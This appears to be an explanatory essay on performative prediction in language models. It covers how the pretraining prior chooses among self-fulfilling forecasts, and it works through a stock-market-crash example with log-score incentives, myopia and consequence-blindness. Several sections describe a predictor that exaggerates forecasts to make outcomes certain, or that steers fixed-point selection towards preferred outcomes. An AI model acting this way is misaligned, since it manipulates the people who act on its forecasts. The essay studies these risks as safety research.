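# How a language model's pretraining prior selects among self-consistent predictions

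## Language models as distributions over text, and predictions that affect their own truth

A self-fulfilling prediction is a prediction that comes true because somebody announced it. The usual example is a bank run. A newspaper reports that a bank may fail, so depositors withdraw their money, and the bank fails. For much of the twentieth century, economists and philosophers argued over whether such effects make social events unpredictable in principle. Machine learning researchers now study them under the name *performative prediction*, which *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, defines as prediction that can change the reality it is about. Often several different predictions would each come true if issued, so accuracy alone does not determine which one to issue.

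Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also make predictions that people read and act on. They write these predictions by continuing a text. If several possible predictions would each come true once published, what determines which one the model writes?

### Pretraining and conditioning

A language model handles text as a sequence of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. In *pretraining*, the first stage of building one, developers run a neural network over an enormous collection of documents and adjust its parameters so that it gives more probability to the token that actually comes next. The penalty at each position is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to that token. After pretraining, the network outputs a probability for every possible next token, given any stretch of text. Multiplying these along a document gives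 the probability of the whole document:

P(x₁, …, x_T) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1})

The network defines a probability distribution over texts. To generate text, a program draws a token from the network's output, appends it to the text, and repeats. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) uses the term *base model* for a network at this stage, before the further training (*post-training*) that turns it into a chatbot.

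A user steers a base model with a *prompt*, a piece of text for it to continue. This is equivalent to *conditioning* the distribution on the prompt, which means keeping only the texts that begin with it and rescaling their probabilities so that they sum to one. Marks and colleagues describe an early way of getting a base model to act as a helpful assistant, by placing fourteen conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's question. The most probable continuation is then another helpful reply, though the network's parameters are unchanged.

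*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) extends this idea by treating a large language model as a predictive model of the world as recorded by a "camera", meaning the whole process by which events led to text on the internet and developers then collected and filtered that text. On this view, a prompt tells the model that certain words appeared in the data, and the continuation reflects whatever state of the world most likely produced them. The inference can run backwards in time. For example, if somebody digs up treasure in Toronto tomorrow, the treasure was probably there yesterday. For forecasts, it matters that a prompt can condition the model only on an observation, not directly on a fact about the world. An article headed "New York Times" may have appeared in the newspaper, or someone may have added the heading to their own article, and the model's distribution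 includes both possibilities.

This hypothesis about what large networks learn is often called the *simulator* view, because on this view the network imitates whatever process wrote the text. Hubinger and colleagues list several alternatives. For example, the network could be a loose collection of heuristics, or an agent that maximises its accuracy over the long run. Marks and colleagues are unsure how completely the simulator view explains chatbots.

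### Three meanings of "prior"

In statistics, a *prior* is a distribution that describes what to expect before seeing some evidence. People use the word for three quite different things connected with language models.

One is the distribution P itself, which gives the probability of each text and of each continuation of a given prompt. Anyone with access to the network can get these probabilities directly from it.

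Another is a distribution over the processes that might have written the text. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, model each document as the product of a hidden "concept" θ, such as the format of a short encyclopaedia biography. Nature first draws θ from a prior P(θ), and θ then generates the words. A model that has learned this distribution continues a prompt by averaging over the concepts that could lie behind it:

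P(continuation | prompt) = Σ_θ P(continuation | θ, prompt) · P(θ | prompt)

An example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose two kinds of writer produce sentences that begin "The probability of a market crash within a year is". Bank economists write 80% of them and always continue with "20%". Writers of gloomy investment newsletters produce the rest and always continue with "90%". Given this prompt, the model assigns "20%" a probability of 0.8. Now suppose the prompt opens with a sentence in capitals that urges readers to get out while they can but adds no information about the market, and that this sentence is sixteen times as common in newsletters as in bank reports. By Bayes' rule, the odds of newsletter to bank become 0.2 × 16 to 0.8 × 1, or four to one, so the model now assigns "90%" a probability of 0.8.

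Xie and colleagues prove that the influence of P(θ) shrinks as a prompt gains examples from one concept, provided that the concept is distinct enough from the others. This prior should therefore matter most when a prompt is short or ambiguous. Their proof assumes that the network fits its training distribution exactly and that the documents come from hidden Markov models, which are simple statistical models that produce much more regular text than the web contains. The formula is therefore a useful idealisation of a real language model. They also trained small networks on artificial text of this kind. The networks learned from examples in the prompt, and this ability depended on the hidden concepts in the training text.

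The remaining sense of "prior" is the learning algorithm's bias: before seeing any data, a neural network is already more likely to compute some functions than others. Researchers can measure this by setting a network's parameters at random and checking which function it computes. According to *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026), Pérez and colleagues found in 2019 that the probabilities differ by orders of magnitude and fall roughly exponentially as functions grow more complex. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) describes a later study by Mingard and colleagues of networks computing functions of true-or-false inputs, which found the same bias towards simple functions however the parameters were drawn. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) says that architecture alone can explain the bias, since untrained networks show it. The bias affects how a network extends its training data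 to unfamiliar cases, such as a model's effect on its own readers, but it is a preference among functions, not a distribution over texts or writers.

*Pretraining prior* here means what the model has learned from its training data about two distributions, one over continuations and one over the processes that produce them.

### A forecast that moves the market

Suppose that an institution which investors follow closely publishes a probability p that the stock market will crash within twelve months. If p is low, investors hold on to their shares. If p is high, many of them sell, and a crash becomes more likely. The *response function* f gives the probability of a crash once p is public. Again with invented numbers, let it be:

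| Published forecast p | Probability of a crash, f(p) |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.4 | 0.1 + 0.5p |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 1.5p − 0.3 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 1.25p − 0.15 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 0.45 + 0.5p |

The pieces meet at f(0.4) = 0.3, f(0.6) = 0.6 and f(0.8) = 0.85. The reaction to most forecasts makes them wrong. For example, if the institution publishes 0.5, the probability of a crash becomes 0.45, and if it publishes 0.7, the probability becomes 0.725. A published forecast p is right only if f(p) = p. Mathematicians call such a value a *fixed point* of f, and it is also what *self-consistent prediction* means for a published probability. On the first piece, solving 0.1 + 0.5p = p gives 0.2. Both middle pieces give 0.6, the point where they meet, and the last piece gives 0.9. There are no other fixed points, because each piece is a straight line with a slope other than 1 and can equal p only once.

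The fixed point at 0.6 is unstable. A forecast of 0.58 brings about a probability of 0.57, and a forecast of 0.62 brings about 0.625, so in both cases the resulting probability is further from 0.6 than the forecast was. Near 0.2, the resulting probability is closer to the fixed point than the forecast was. For example, a forecast of 0.25 leads to 0.225, which is half as far from 0.2. The difference is due to the slope of f, which is 0.5 around 0.2 and around 0.9, but 1.5 just below 0.6 and 1.25 just above it. An institution that kept revising its forecast to match the resulting probability would stay at 0.6 only if it started exactly there. Otherwise it would drift down to 0.2 if it started below 0.6, or up to 0.9 if it started above.

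Examples in the literature have the same structure. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives a bank-run example with fixed points at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) describes investors who read a forecast of a startup's success, with stable fixed points at 0.1 and 0.9 and an unstable one at 0.8. If f is continuous and crosses the line f(p) = p downwards at two places, it must cross back upwards somewhere in between, and that crossing is unstable.

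Oesterheld and colleagues point to two standard theorems about fixed points. If f is continuous, there is at least one (Brouwer), and if f brings any two forecasts closer together by at least some fixed proportion, there is exactly one (Banach). The crash function is continuous but pushes forecasts apart between 0.4 and 0.8, so only Brouwer's theorem applies to it. If f is not continuous, there may be no fixed point. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, imagine a government that imposes social distancing exactly when the forecast probability of many Covid-19 cases exceeds one half. Distancing prevents the cases, and without it they are certain, so every forecast is wrong.

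Heitzig traces the existence result to 1954 papers by Grunberg and Modigliani and by Simon, who were answering the claim that correct public predictions are impossible. The result's weakness is that it doesn't determine which correct prediction to make. In the crash example, a forecaster could honestly announce either 0.2 or 0.9, but the two predictions would have very different consequences for anyone who owns shares. Heitzig says that choosing among the solutions "is an act". A forecaster whose pay depended on accuracy would have a reason to favour 0.9, where the outcome is least uncertain, but a base model isn't paid, so it doesn't have that reason.

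### Published probabilities and published texts

So far, the institution has published a probability of a crash and investors have reacted to it. A fixed point of f is a *self-consistent distribution*, meaning that the published probability is calibrated. For example, if 0.2 is a fixed point, crashes follow about 20% of the time when the institution publishes 0.2.

A language model assigns probabilities to a vast number of continuations, but a reader usually sees only one, drawn at random. For example, a model prompted for next year's financial news might write an article reporting either a crash or a calm year. Such an article is a *self-consistent sample* if its claims hold in a world where someone published it.

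In the crash example, an article can be very likely to come true once published even though its forecast is not a fixed point of f. If readers are as credulous as possible, they treat the crash article as a forecast of 1 and the calm article as a forecast of 0. Neither 1 nor 0 is a fixed point, since f(1) = 0.95 and f(0) = 0.1. But the crash article, if published, comes true 95% of the time, and the calm article 90% of the time.

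Now let q be the probability that the model writes the crash article. Over many repetitions crashes happen with frequency 0.95q + 0.1(1 − q), and articles come true with frequency 0.95q + 0.9(1 − q):

| Probability q of writing the crash article | Frequency of crashes | Share of articles that come true |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.27 | 0.91 |
| 0.9 | 0.865 | 0.945 |

Crashes become more than three times as common while accuracy hardly changes, so someone who checked only the model's record would struggle to tell the two cases apart. Crash articles are as frequent as crashes only when q = 2/3. This value is not a fixed point of f either, because readers react to the article they read and never see q.

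A sampled text can itself state a probability. If the model writes "the chance of a crash is 20%", investors react to that figure and the statement is correct, because f(0.2) = 0.2. The 20% is a claim about the market, which is separate from the model's probability of writing "20%". The model might have given a probability of 0.7 to writing "20%" and 0.25 to writing "90%", but changing those probabilities would not make either statement less true once it is published.

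Both kinds of self-consistency differ from coherence, which is a text's agreement with itself. A reader can check from the page alone that an article's headline, dates and figures match, but whether its claims would still be true after publication depends on how readers react. A coherent article may therefore be false in every world where anyone publishes it, while one that gives two different dates for the crash might still set off the selling. Pretraining teaches coherence fairly directly, because most documents are coherent and their earlier parts help to predict their later parts.

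Hubinger and colleagues observe that a model's own predictions have never influenced the data it trains on, so the data give it no incentive either to account for that influence or to ignore it. If they are right, pretraining gives the model no reason to choose between "20%" and "90%" based on what each would cause. The prior then determines the choice, so the model writes whichever figure is more probable after that prompt, given who tends to write such sentences and what they tend to write next. This claim would be wrong if base models favored the forecasts that score best once published, such as 0.9 in the crash example, in cases where the training text makes another answer more likely.

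## Why the pretraining loss does not choose among self-consistent predictions

In pretraining, developers compare a model's output with text that somebody has already written. *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026) gives the standard loss for a collection of N documents:

L(θ) = − Σᵢ Σₖ log P_θ(xᵢ,ₖ | xᵢ,₁, …, xᵢ,ₖ₋₁)

Here xᵢ,ₖ is the k-th token of document i, and θ is the network's parameters. Changing θ changes the probability the network gives to each token, but not the tokens themselves. In contrast, when someone is scored on the accuracy of their public forecasts, the forecasts help determine the outcomes they are scored against.

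### The loss on text that already exists

Take one prompt that occurs n times in the training text. Let d(y) be the share of those occurrences in which the token y comes next, and let q(y) be the probability that the network gives to y. Together these occurrences add the following amount to the loss:

−n Σ_y d(y) log q(y) = n [H(d) + KL(d ‖ q)]

The entropy H(d) measures how unpredictable the next token is and depends only on the text. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(d ‖ q) measures how far q is from d and is zero only when they are equal. So the loss on this prompt has a single minimum, where the network's probabilities match the frequencies in the text.

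In the earlier example, 80% of the crash sentences continue with "20%" (the bank economists' figure) and the rest with "90%" (the newsletters'). If each figure is one token, a network that gives "20%" a probability of 0.8 and "90%" a probability of 0.2 has an average loss of 0.50 on that token. Swapping the two probabilities would raise the loss to 1.33. Both losses would be the same even if every newsletter had frightened its readers into causing a crash and every bank forecast had turned out wrong. Reports of the crashes might appear elsewhere in the training text, but the loss on those reports would also measure only how well the network predicts their words.

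The same holds within a single document. During training, the network receives the true preceding tokens at every position, a procedure known as *teacher forcing* (*The pitfalls of next-token prediction*, 2024). It receives its own earlier output only when it generates text. If it predicts "90%" where the economist wrote "20%", it must next predict what the economist wrote after "20%".

No real network reaches the minimum loss on every prompt. According to *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025), if a model comes close to the minimum, no recurrent neural network of limited size can reliably tell passages of its output from the training text. This extends the argument from single figures to passages, such as a forecast with its reasons. But the guarantee is an average over prompts from the training distribution, so it may not hold for an unfamiliar prompt.

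### A forecaster scored on the outcome

Oesterheld and colleagues point out that the loss used to train language models is the *logarithmic scoring rule* with its sign reversed. Under this rule, a forecaster who publishes a probability p receives ln p if the event happens and ln(1 − p) if it doesn't. What separates the two cases is therefore the source of the outcome, since the formula is the same. In the crash example the outcome depends on the forecast through the response function f, so the expected score is

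S(p) = f(p) ln p + (1 − f(p)) ln(1 − p)

| Published forecast p | Probability of a crash, f(p) | Expected log score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | −0.67 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.33 |
| 0.98 | 0.94 | −0.25 |

Of the three fixed points, 0.9 gives the best score. But the forecaster can score better still by publishing about 0.98, although the true probability is then only 0.94. The exaggerated forecast makes a crash more likely, and the more certain outcome improves the score by more than the slight error worsens it.

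The derivative of the score shows how this happens:

S′(p) = (f(p) − p) / (p(1 − p)) + f′(p) ln(p / (1 − p))

The fraction on the left pushes the forecast towards the true probability and is zero at any fixed point. The term containing f′(p), the slope of the response function, is the gain in score from influencing the outcome. At a forecast of 0.9, this term equals 0.5 × ln 9, or about 1.1, so raising the forecast improves the score. At 0.2 it is about −0.69, so lowering the forecast improves the score. For a training prompt with two possible next tokens, the corresponding derivative is (d − q) / (q(1 − q)), where d is the frequency of one of the tokens and q is its predicted probability. This derivative has no influence term because d does not depend on the network's output.

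A scoring rule is *strictly proper* if honest reporting alone gives the best expected score when the report cannot affect the outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that this guarantee fails once reports have influence. For every strictly proper rule, some response functions have exactly one fixed point, but a different report scores higher. This is true even among functions that dampen the forecaster's influence. If a smooth response function is drawn at random, then under fairly mild conditions the best report is almost surely not a fixed point, unless it lies at the edge of the range. This is because only the influence term of the derivative above remains at a fixed point, and under the log score that term is zero only if f′(p) = 0 or p = 1/2.

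They also bound the error. Let G(p) be the expected score of an honest forecaster when the true probability is p. For a yes-or-no event, the best report satisfies

|p − f(p)| ≤ |f′(p)| · |G′(p)| / G″(p)

The error can be large only if the forecast strongly affects the outcome, or if the score changes a lot with the probability (large G′) but penalizes misreporting only weakly (small G″). In the crash example, the right-hand side is 0.04 at the best report, exactly the size of the error. In the general version, the error is at most L_f L_G / γ, where L_f and L_G are upper limits on the slopes of f and G, and γ is a lower limit on G's curvature. Oesterheld and colleagues simulated 948 random response functions with five possible outcomes, using a quadratic score, and found an average distance of 0.10 between the best report and the true distribution.

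Changing the scoring rule does not fully remove the problem. For yes-or-no events, Oesterheld and colleagues construct rules that make the error arbitrarily small, but the stakes then vary enormously across the probability range. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. Even a rule that keeps reports accurate still rewards some fixed points more than others. Because G is convex, the most rewarded fixed point is always the lowest or the highest, so in the crash example it is 0.2 or 0.9, never 0.6.

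*Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) shows that people's reactions can make a predictor more accurate even when its forecasting does not improve. In one experiment, participants made the same choice in five rounds and learned after each whether an AI had predicted it correctly. The AI followed a fixed policy, yet its overall accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2%. Accuracy rose when it always predicted one of the two options and stayed roughly level when it always predicted the other. A system trained on that record would receive increasing reward for the prediction that people had adapted to. Reinforcement learning on outcomes can introduce such a reward after pretraining, but the pretraining loss does not measure whether the model's own forecasts came true.

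### Gradients between token positions

The blog post *How LLMs are and are not myopic* argues that current language models are not *myopic*, in the sense of being optimized only for the next prediction. These models are *transformers*, networks in which the computation at each token can use stored results from earlier tokens. During training, errors on later tokens also adjust the earlier computation, so a model may predict the next token slightly less accurately in order to predict later ones better. Training might therefore seem to favor writing whatever makes the rest of an article easy to predict.

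Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, wrote out the relevant part of the gradient. If θᵢ denotes the parameters as the network uses them at position i, and ℓⱼ the expected loss at position j, the full gradient is

∇L = Σᵢ Σ_{j ≥ i} ∇_{θᵢ} ℓⱼ

The terms with j > i train earlier computation to help with later predictions. Wu and colleagues removed them and compared the resulting models with ordinary ones. On an artificial task that required preparing intermediate results in advance, ordinary models had a normalised loss below 0.1. The modified models scored between 0.97 and 1.26, where 1.26 is the loss of a model that always answers zero. On natural language, the modification reduced performance only slightly at the size of GPT-2, but the reduction was no longer negligible for the larger Pythia 2.8B. The blog post reports the same trend from informal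 experiments, without figures.

So language models prepare for later tokens, and larger models probably do so more. But every ℓⱼ compares the network's output with a token from the data. A commenter on the blog post gives the example of a small model that predicts z₁ from x, and then z₂ from x and z₁. Suppose z₂ is trivial to predict when z₁ = 0 and hard otherwise. Training still does not push the model toward predicting z₁ = 0 more often, because the model receives the true z₁ before it predicts z₂.

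In the crash example, articles headlined "Crash" might all continue in the same way, while articles about calm years varied. A network that gave "Crash" more probability than its frequency in the text would have a higher loss on headlines. Its loss on the rest of the article would be no lower, because under teacher forcing the real headline comes next whatever the network predicted. Gradients from later positions therefore improve what the network computes at earlier positions for later use, but they don't reward it for making the text easier to predict. They could favour one self-consistent prediction over another only if developers fed the model's own samples back in during training and let the later loss adjust how the model chose them.

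### What the data leave open

None of this determines what a model does in situations its training text doesn't cover, such as when its own forecast is published. Hubinger and colleagues observed that training on this data rewards neither accounting for the forecast's influence nor ignoring it.

Multiplying the influence term in the derivative of the log score by a number λ gives a family of forecasters. A forecaster with λ = 1 maximises the score, while one with λ = 0 accepts any fixed point. On text that already exists, nothing responds to the model's output, so f′ is zero and the influence term vanishes. All these forecasters then make the same predictions and have the same training loss. Once the model's predictions can be published, which forecaster it resembles depends on *generalisation*, meaning how a network extends what it learned to new cases.

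*Underspecification of Oracle AI*, a blog post by Rubi and Johannes, introduces the term *consequence-blind* for a predictor that ignores every connection between its prediction and the world it is predicting. Such a predictor treats the probability of the crash as a fixed fact about the world, so it treats only one answer as right. A forecaster can also be honest without being consequence-blind, by working out the effect of each possible answer and then reporting any of the self-consistent ones, 0.2, 0.6 or 0.9. Something other than accuracy would have to determine which of the three it reports. Only a forecaster that maximises the score has a reason to report 0.98.

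Rubi and Johannes think complete consequence-blindness is unlikely to arise by default, and they know of no training method that would make it more likely. A blind predictor must ignore both its effect on readers and any evidence its answer gives about what similar models will say. A model that considers either can match a blind one on every training example, so the loss does not select against it. Hubinger and colleagues describe other ways a prediction can affect its own success, including through AI systems that try to anticipate it. They also say it is extremely difficult to control which decision rule a network ends up with.

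These arguments come without experiments, and the missing incentive counts equally against awareness of consequences. Rubi and Johannes themselves suggest that honest reporting may be the more likely result. Both an honest reporter and a score maximiser must estimate probabilities, but the maximiser needs an extra calculation that doesn't help in training, so a learning process biased towards simple functions should tend to leave it out. This is evidence against score maximising, but it doesn't show that the model is blind to consequences.

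The claim about base models can hold even if a model foresees the effects of its answers. The model could predict exactly how investors will react to "90%" and still give that answer its ordinary probability, provided that nothing in its computation ranks answers by what they would cause. The people whose writing it imitates may rank answers that way. For example, a central banker chooses words with the market in mind, and a model that continues the banker's speech should reproduce that kind of wording. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* makes the same point about power-seeking characters, whose actions in generated text serve the character's aims and not the model's. A manipulative forecast is therefore only weak evidence that the model itself is trying to influence anyone.

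Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, propose a system for which the absence of such an incentive is a design requirement. Its training must be *consequence-invariant*: neither the objective nor the parameter updates may use any signal about the effects of deploying the predictor's answers. *AI Safety* (2026) contrasts this with current frontier models, whose training does reward downstream effects. Bengio and colleagues would allow the system to publish a probability q for an event y, given a context x, if

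q = Q(y | x, do(publish q))

where Q is the predictor's estimate and "do" means treating publication as an action that may change the future. They note that this equation can have several solutions or none, and they leave the choice to a separate program with explicit criteria that people can audit. They need that program because training on fixed data doesn't make the choice. A base model has no such program, which leaves the choice to what it learned from text.

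Their requirement also covers how developers choose a final model, because outcomes can influence that choice. Developers save copies of a network at intervals during training and keep the best one. If they picked the copy whose published forecasts had most often come true, they would favour self-fulfilling forecasts, even though each copy had learned only from old text. The claim about base models assumes that developers choose using text the models could not have influenced.

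### Models that pursue accuracy

Hubinger and colleagues warn that a predictor maximising accuracy would favour certain fixed points even if it were myopic. Although it would optimise only one prediction at a time, a single prediction can affect its own outcome. They expect such a predictor to favour fixed points where the outcome is almost certain once the prediction is released, and they worry that very predictable worlds may be bad for people.

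The argument is sound for a predictor with that aim, as the score of 0.98 in the crash example shows. However, developers use the pretraining loss to adjust a network, and it doesn't follow that the network has learned to pursue a low loss in new situations. Hubinger and colleagues say it is plausible that models will generally maximise accuracy, but they don't assume it. The claim about base models would fail only if pretraining produced a network that treats accuracy after publication as a goal, recognises when its output will be published, and estimates readers' reactions well enough to exploit them.

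Researchers could test this by giving a base model the same evidence about the market under two prompts, one for a private note and one for a forecast that investors will read, and comparing its answers. A difference alone wouldn't be enough, because human forecasters also write differently for the public. But if base models reliably moved towards the best-scoring forecast even when human writers in the same position would rarely make it, that would be strong evidence against the claim.

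### Copies that wrote the training text

The argument so far assumes that the training text is independent of the model. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* notes that this assumption becomes less accurate as more of the text comes from language models. A model might then infer that earlier copies of itself wrote the passage it is predicting, and that its own answer is therefore evidence of what they wrote. Hubinger and colleagues describe a similar possibility at deployment, where a model predicts that other AI systems will answer as it does and picks an answer that will be self-fulfilling for all of them.

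Suppose that close copies of a model wrote every continuation of the crash sentence, and that the model's predictions assume its answer determines theirs. If it gives "20%" a probability of 1, then under this assumption they all wrote "20%" and its expected loss is zero. Giving "90%" a probability of 1 also makes the expected loss zero. A mixture of the two has a higher expected loss, up to 0.69 when they are equally likely. The expected loss on the figure therefore favours certainty but gives no reason to prefer either figure. To choose between them, the model would also have to take the later text into account, for example by choosing the figure whose consequences make that text most predictable.

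Training doesn't reward this way of thinking. The copies' text is as fixed as any other when developers compute a gradient, so a model that answers "20%" where the copies wrote "90%" incurs a high loss whatever it has inferred about them. Once the model's probabilities match the text, the loss exerts no further pressure in either direction. The objection would succeed only if close copies had written much of the relevant text, the model could recognise that text, and the model already reasoned from its own answer to theirs by accident of how it generalised. Without such reasoning, training on model-written text still changes a model's predictions, but it does so by changing d, the frequencies that the loss compares them with.

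## How a model treats its own output inside the world it predicts

Suppose a user asks a language model for the probability of a stock market crash, and the prompt makes clear that investors will read the answer. The probability then depends on the answer, which the model has not yet written. To predict the market, the model has to assume something about its own output, and training on old text does not favour any particular assumption.

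A model could assume that its forecast will match what forecasters of its kind usually predict. It could predict how a copy of itself would answer the same question, and stop after a few rounds of this. Or it could consider complete accounts of the coming year and keep those in which the forecast turns out right. The prior enters each calculation at a different point, so the same beliefs about forecasters can lead to quite different forecasts.

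### Assuming a typical forecast

Rubi and Johannes describe a predictor that replaces every reference to its own prediction with a prior over its own outputs, or with the output of some simpler system. Suppose that in the crash example this prior puts 70% on a forecast of 0.2 and 30% on a forecast of 0.9. The model then predicts

0.7 · f(0.2) + 0.3 · f(0.9) = 0.7 · 0.2 + 0.3 · 0.9 = 0.41

The calculation always gives exactly one answer, because the assumed forecasts don't depend on the result. But the answer is usually not self-consistent. If the model publishes 0.41, the probability of a crash becomes f(0.41) = 0.315, so the forecast is wrong by 0.095. No forecast in this example can be wrong by more than 0.1. The assumption that the model would publish either 0.2 or 0.9 is also false.

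The error can be much larger when a forecast is self-defeating. In the Covid example from Boeken and colleagues, any forecast above one half triggers the distancing that prevents the cases. With the same 70/30 prior, the model expects no distancing with probability 0.7, so it predicts many cases with probability 0.7. Once that forecast is published, the government acts and the true probability falls to zero.

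Rubi and Johannes think this kind of reasoning is relatively safe because the predictor never has to look for a fixed point, but they leave open which prior it would use. Hubinger and colleagues write that such an approximation "isn't necessarily dangerous", but they worry that nobody knows how the prior would be chosen or what predictions it would lead to. The crash example supports their concern. If the prior puts a weight w on 0.9 and the rest on 0.2, the prediction is 0.2 + 0.7w, which can be anything from 0.2 to 0.9. With w = 0.8, the model publishes 0.76 and the probability of a crash rises to 0.8, although the calculation was not designed to cause a crash. A simpler system that always repeated a historical crash rate of 0.1 would instead lead the model to publish f(0.1) = 0.15.

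For a base model, the obvious source of this prior is the pretraining prior, which is what the training text leads it to expect a predictor to say. But a base model may not do the calculation. If it just imitates forecasters, it writes "20%" with probability 0.7 and "90%" with probability 0.3, and either figure is correct once published. A model arrives at 0.41 only if it uses its beliefs about forecasters to reason about the market, and here the extra reasoning makes its forecast worse.

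### Reasoning to a limited depth

A model that had arrived at 0.41 could go on to ask what would happen if it published 0.41. The answer, 0.315, is a new candidate. Publishing that would lead to 0.2575, and so on towards 0.2. Each step applies f once more. Here is the same process from three other starting guesses:

| Steps | Starting at 0.5 | Starting at 0.58 | Starting at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
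| 1 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.725 |
| 2 | 0.375 | 0.555 | 0.756 |
| 3 | 0.288 | 0.533 | 0.795 |
| 5 | 0.222 | 0.448 | 0.872 |
| 10 | 0.201 | 0.211 | 0.899 |

Starting guesses below the unstable fixed point at 0.6 lead to 0.2, and those above it lead to 0.9. The prior supplies the starting guess, so it selects the fixed point, even though no step of the calculation compares 0.2 with 0.9.

The final forecast also depends on how the prior supplies the starting guess. If the model draws a forecast from the 70/30 prior, it starts at a fixed point and stays there, so it ends at 0.2 with probability 0.7 and at 0.9 with probability 0.3. If it starts from the prior's average, 0.41, it always moves towards 0.2. It would move towards 0.9 only if the average exceeded 0.6, which requires the prior to give 0.9 a weight of more than 4/7, or about 57%. With a weight of 55%, 0.9 is the more likely forecast under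 the prior, but the model starts from 0.585 and moves towards 0.2.

In Heitzig's startup example, the process starts from the "no-information baseline", the probability of success if the predictor declines to answer. Heitzig sets it at 0.4. This is below the unstable point at 0.8, so the process leads to 0.1 rather than the optimistic fixed point at 0.9. Choosing the nearest stable point can give a different result, because it puts the boundary halfway between the two stable points, regardless of where people's reactions change direction. In the crash example, the halfway point is 0.55, so a guess of 0.58 is nearer to 0.9, but the process leads from it to 0.2.

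Heitzig objects to any procedure that picks a single fixed point, because a capable system could learn to steer the procedure towards outcomes it prefers. The starting guess is easy to manipulate, since moving it from 0.59 to 0.61 changes the final forecast from 0.2 to 0.9. Heitzig would rather publish a range. If f is continuous and never decreases, and if announcing a range provokes only reactions that its individual values would provoke, the smallest suitable interval runs from the baseline to the fixed point it leads to. With a baseline of 0.3 in the crash example, the predictor would publish "between 0.2 and 0.3".

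Treutlein and Hudson, in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, give conditions under which repeatedly applying f converges. It converges to the same fixed point from any starting forecast if f always brings forecasts closer together by at least a fixed proportion. It converges to a particular fixed point from nearby forecasts if the slope of f there is strictly between −1 and 1. Otherwise it may not converge. In the Covid example, a forecast of 0.2 leads to 1, a forecast of 1 leads to 0, and a forecast of 0 leads back to 1. A model that reasoned this way would predict either certain disaster or certain safety, depending on whether it stopped after an odd or an even number of steps.

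Treutlein and Hudson suggest that training on historical data could produce a predictor of this kind, since a model gains nothing on old data by influencing the outcome. They prefer this predictor to one that maximises its score, because it reports what it believes and does not optimise its choice of fixed point. Hubinger and colleagues, who include both of them, nevertheless describe a model that solves for a fixed point as more dangerous than one that uses a prior or stops at a limited depth. They are concerned about a model that chooses its prediction for its effect on the outcome. A prediction reached by applying f repeatedly isn't chosen that way, but it can still end up at 0.9 and help cause a crash.

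### Fixed points without self-awareness

All of this can happen even if the model doesn't recognise itself as the forecaster. The 2019 blog post *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness* describes an imaginary forecasting machine, the "Predict-O-Matic", that simulates itself in detail. The simulated machine also simulates itself, and so on. An exact simulation could use up all the machine's computing power and crash it. But if the machine underestimates its computing power, it simulates a weaker copy, which simulates a still weaker one, and the first copy to crash may be near the bottom of the chain. The copy just above it predicts a world without a forecast. The next copy up predicts a world in which people have read that prediction, and each further level applies f once more. If the probability of a stock market crash without a forecast is 0.3, the levels going up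 from that copy predict 0.3, 0.25 and 0.225.

In a language model, the chain would more plausibly fade out than crash, with each self-model cruder than the one above it and the last little more than a stereotype of what forecasters say. The effect of this crudeness depends on f. Around 0.2 and 0.9, each level halves the error of the level below, so a stereotype that is wrong by 0.1 leaves an error of about 0.01 after three levels. Around 0.6, each level enlarges the error by a quarter or a half, so a poor stereotype can put the final forecast in the wrong basin.

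Repeated questioning has the same effect, according to the post. If the operators keep asking about the crash and the machine is informed of its previous answer each time, every answer is f applied to the one before. The machine might predict this and give the final answer at once. Two machines with no information about themselves could also reach a fixed point together, as long as each received the other's predictions.

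Rubi and Johannes make a related argument about predictors that treat their own answers as unseen. They imagine OpenAI and DeepMind each using such a predictor to forecast semiconductor prices. Each predictor ignores its own influence but accounts for the other's, so the only predictions they can settle on are fixed points. With n such predictors, the reasoning is n steps deep. Even a single consequence-blind predictor could reach a fixed point by modeling the machine it runs on as another object in the world. Withholding from a model the fact that it is the forecaster therefore gives little protection if its predictions account for the existence of similar forecasters.

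### Stories in which the forecast comes true

The 2019 post describes another way to reach a fixed point, which requires only a belief that some predictor is nearly always right. Suppose that a machine writes a story about the future and revises it until it is plausible. In the first draft, a trusted forecaster publishes 0.5, which makes the probability of a crash 0.45. It is implausible that a trusted forecaster would be wrong, so the machine changes the forecast to 0.45, and the market's reaction changes again. The revisions stop at a fixed point. In a later comment, the post's author concedes that this isn't certain to happen, because making the forecast accurate may make another part of the story less plausible. Stories with a self-fulfilling forecast would still be among the most plausible.

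A language model assigns a probability to every story, so conditioning shows what effect such a belief would have. We consider four stories under the 70/30 prior. A forecast of 0.2 counts as the headline call "no crash", and a forecast of 0.9 counts as "crash".

| Forecast | Outcome | Probability | Probability if the headline call comes true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | No crash | 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 | 0.67 |
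| 0.2 | Crash | 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 | 0 |
| 0.9 | Crash | 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 | 0.33 |
| 0.9 | No crash | 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 | 0 |

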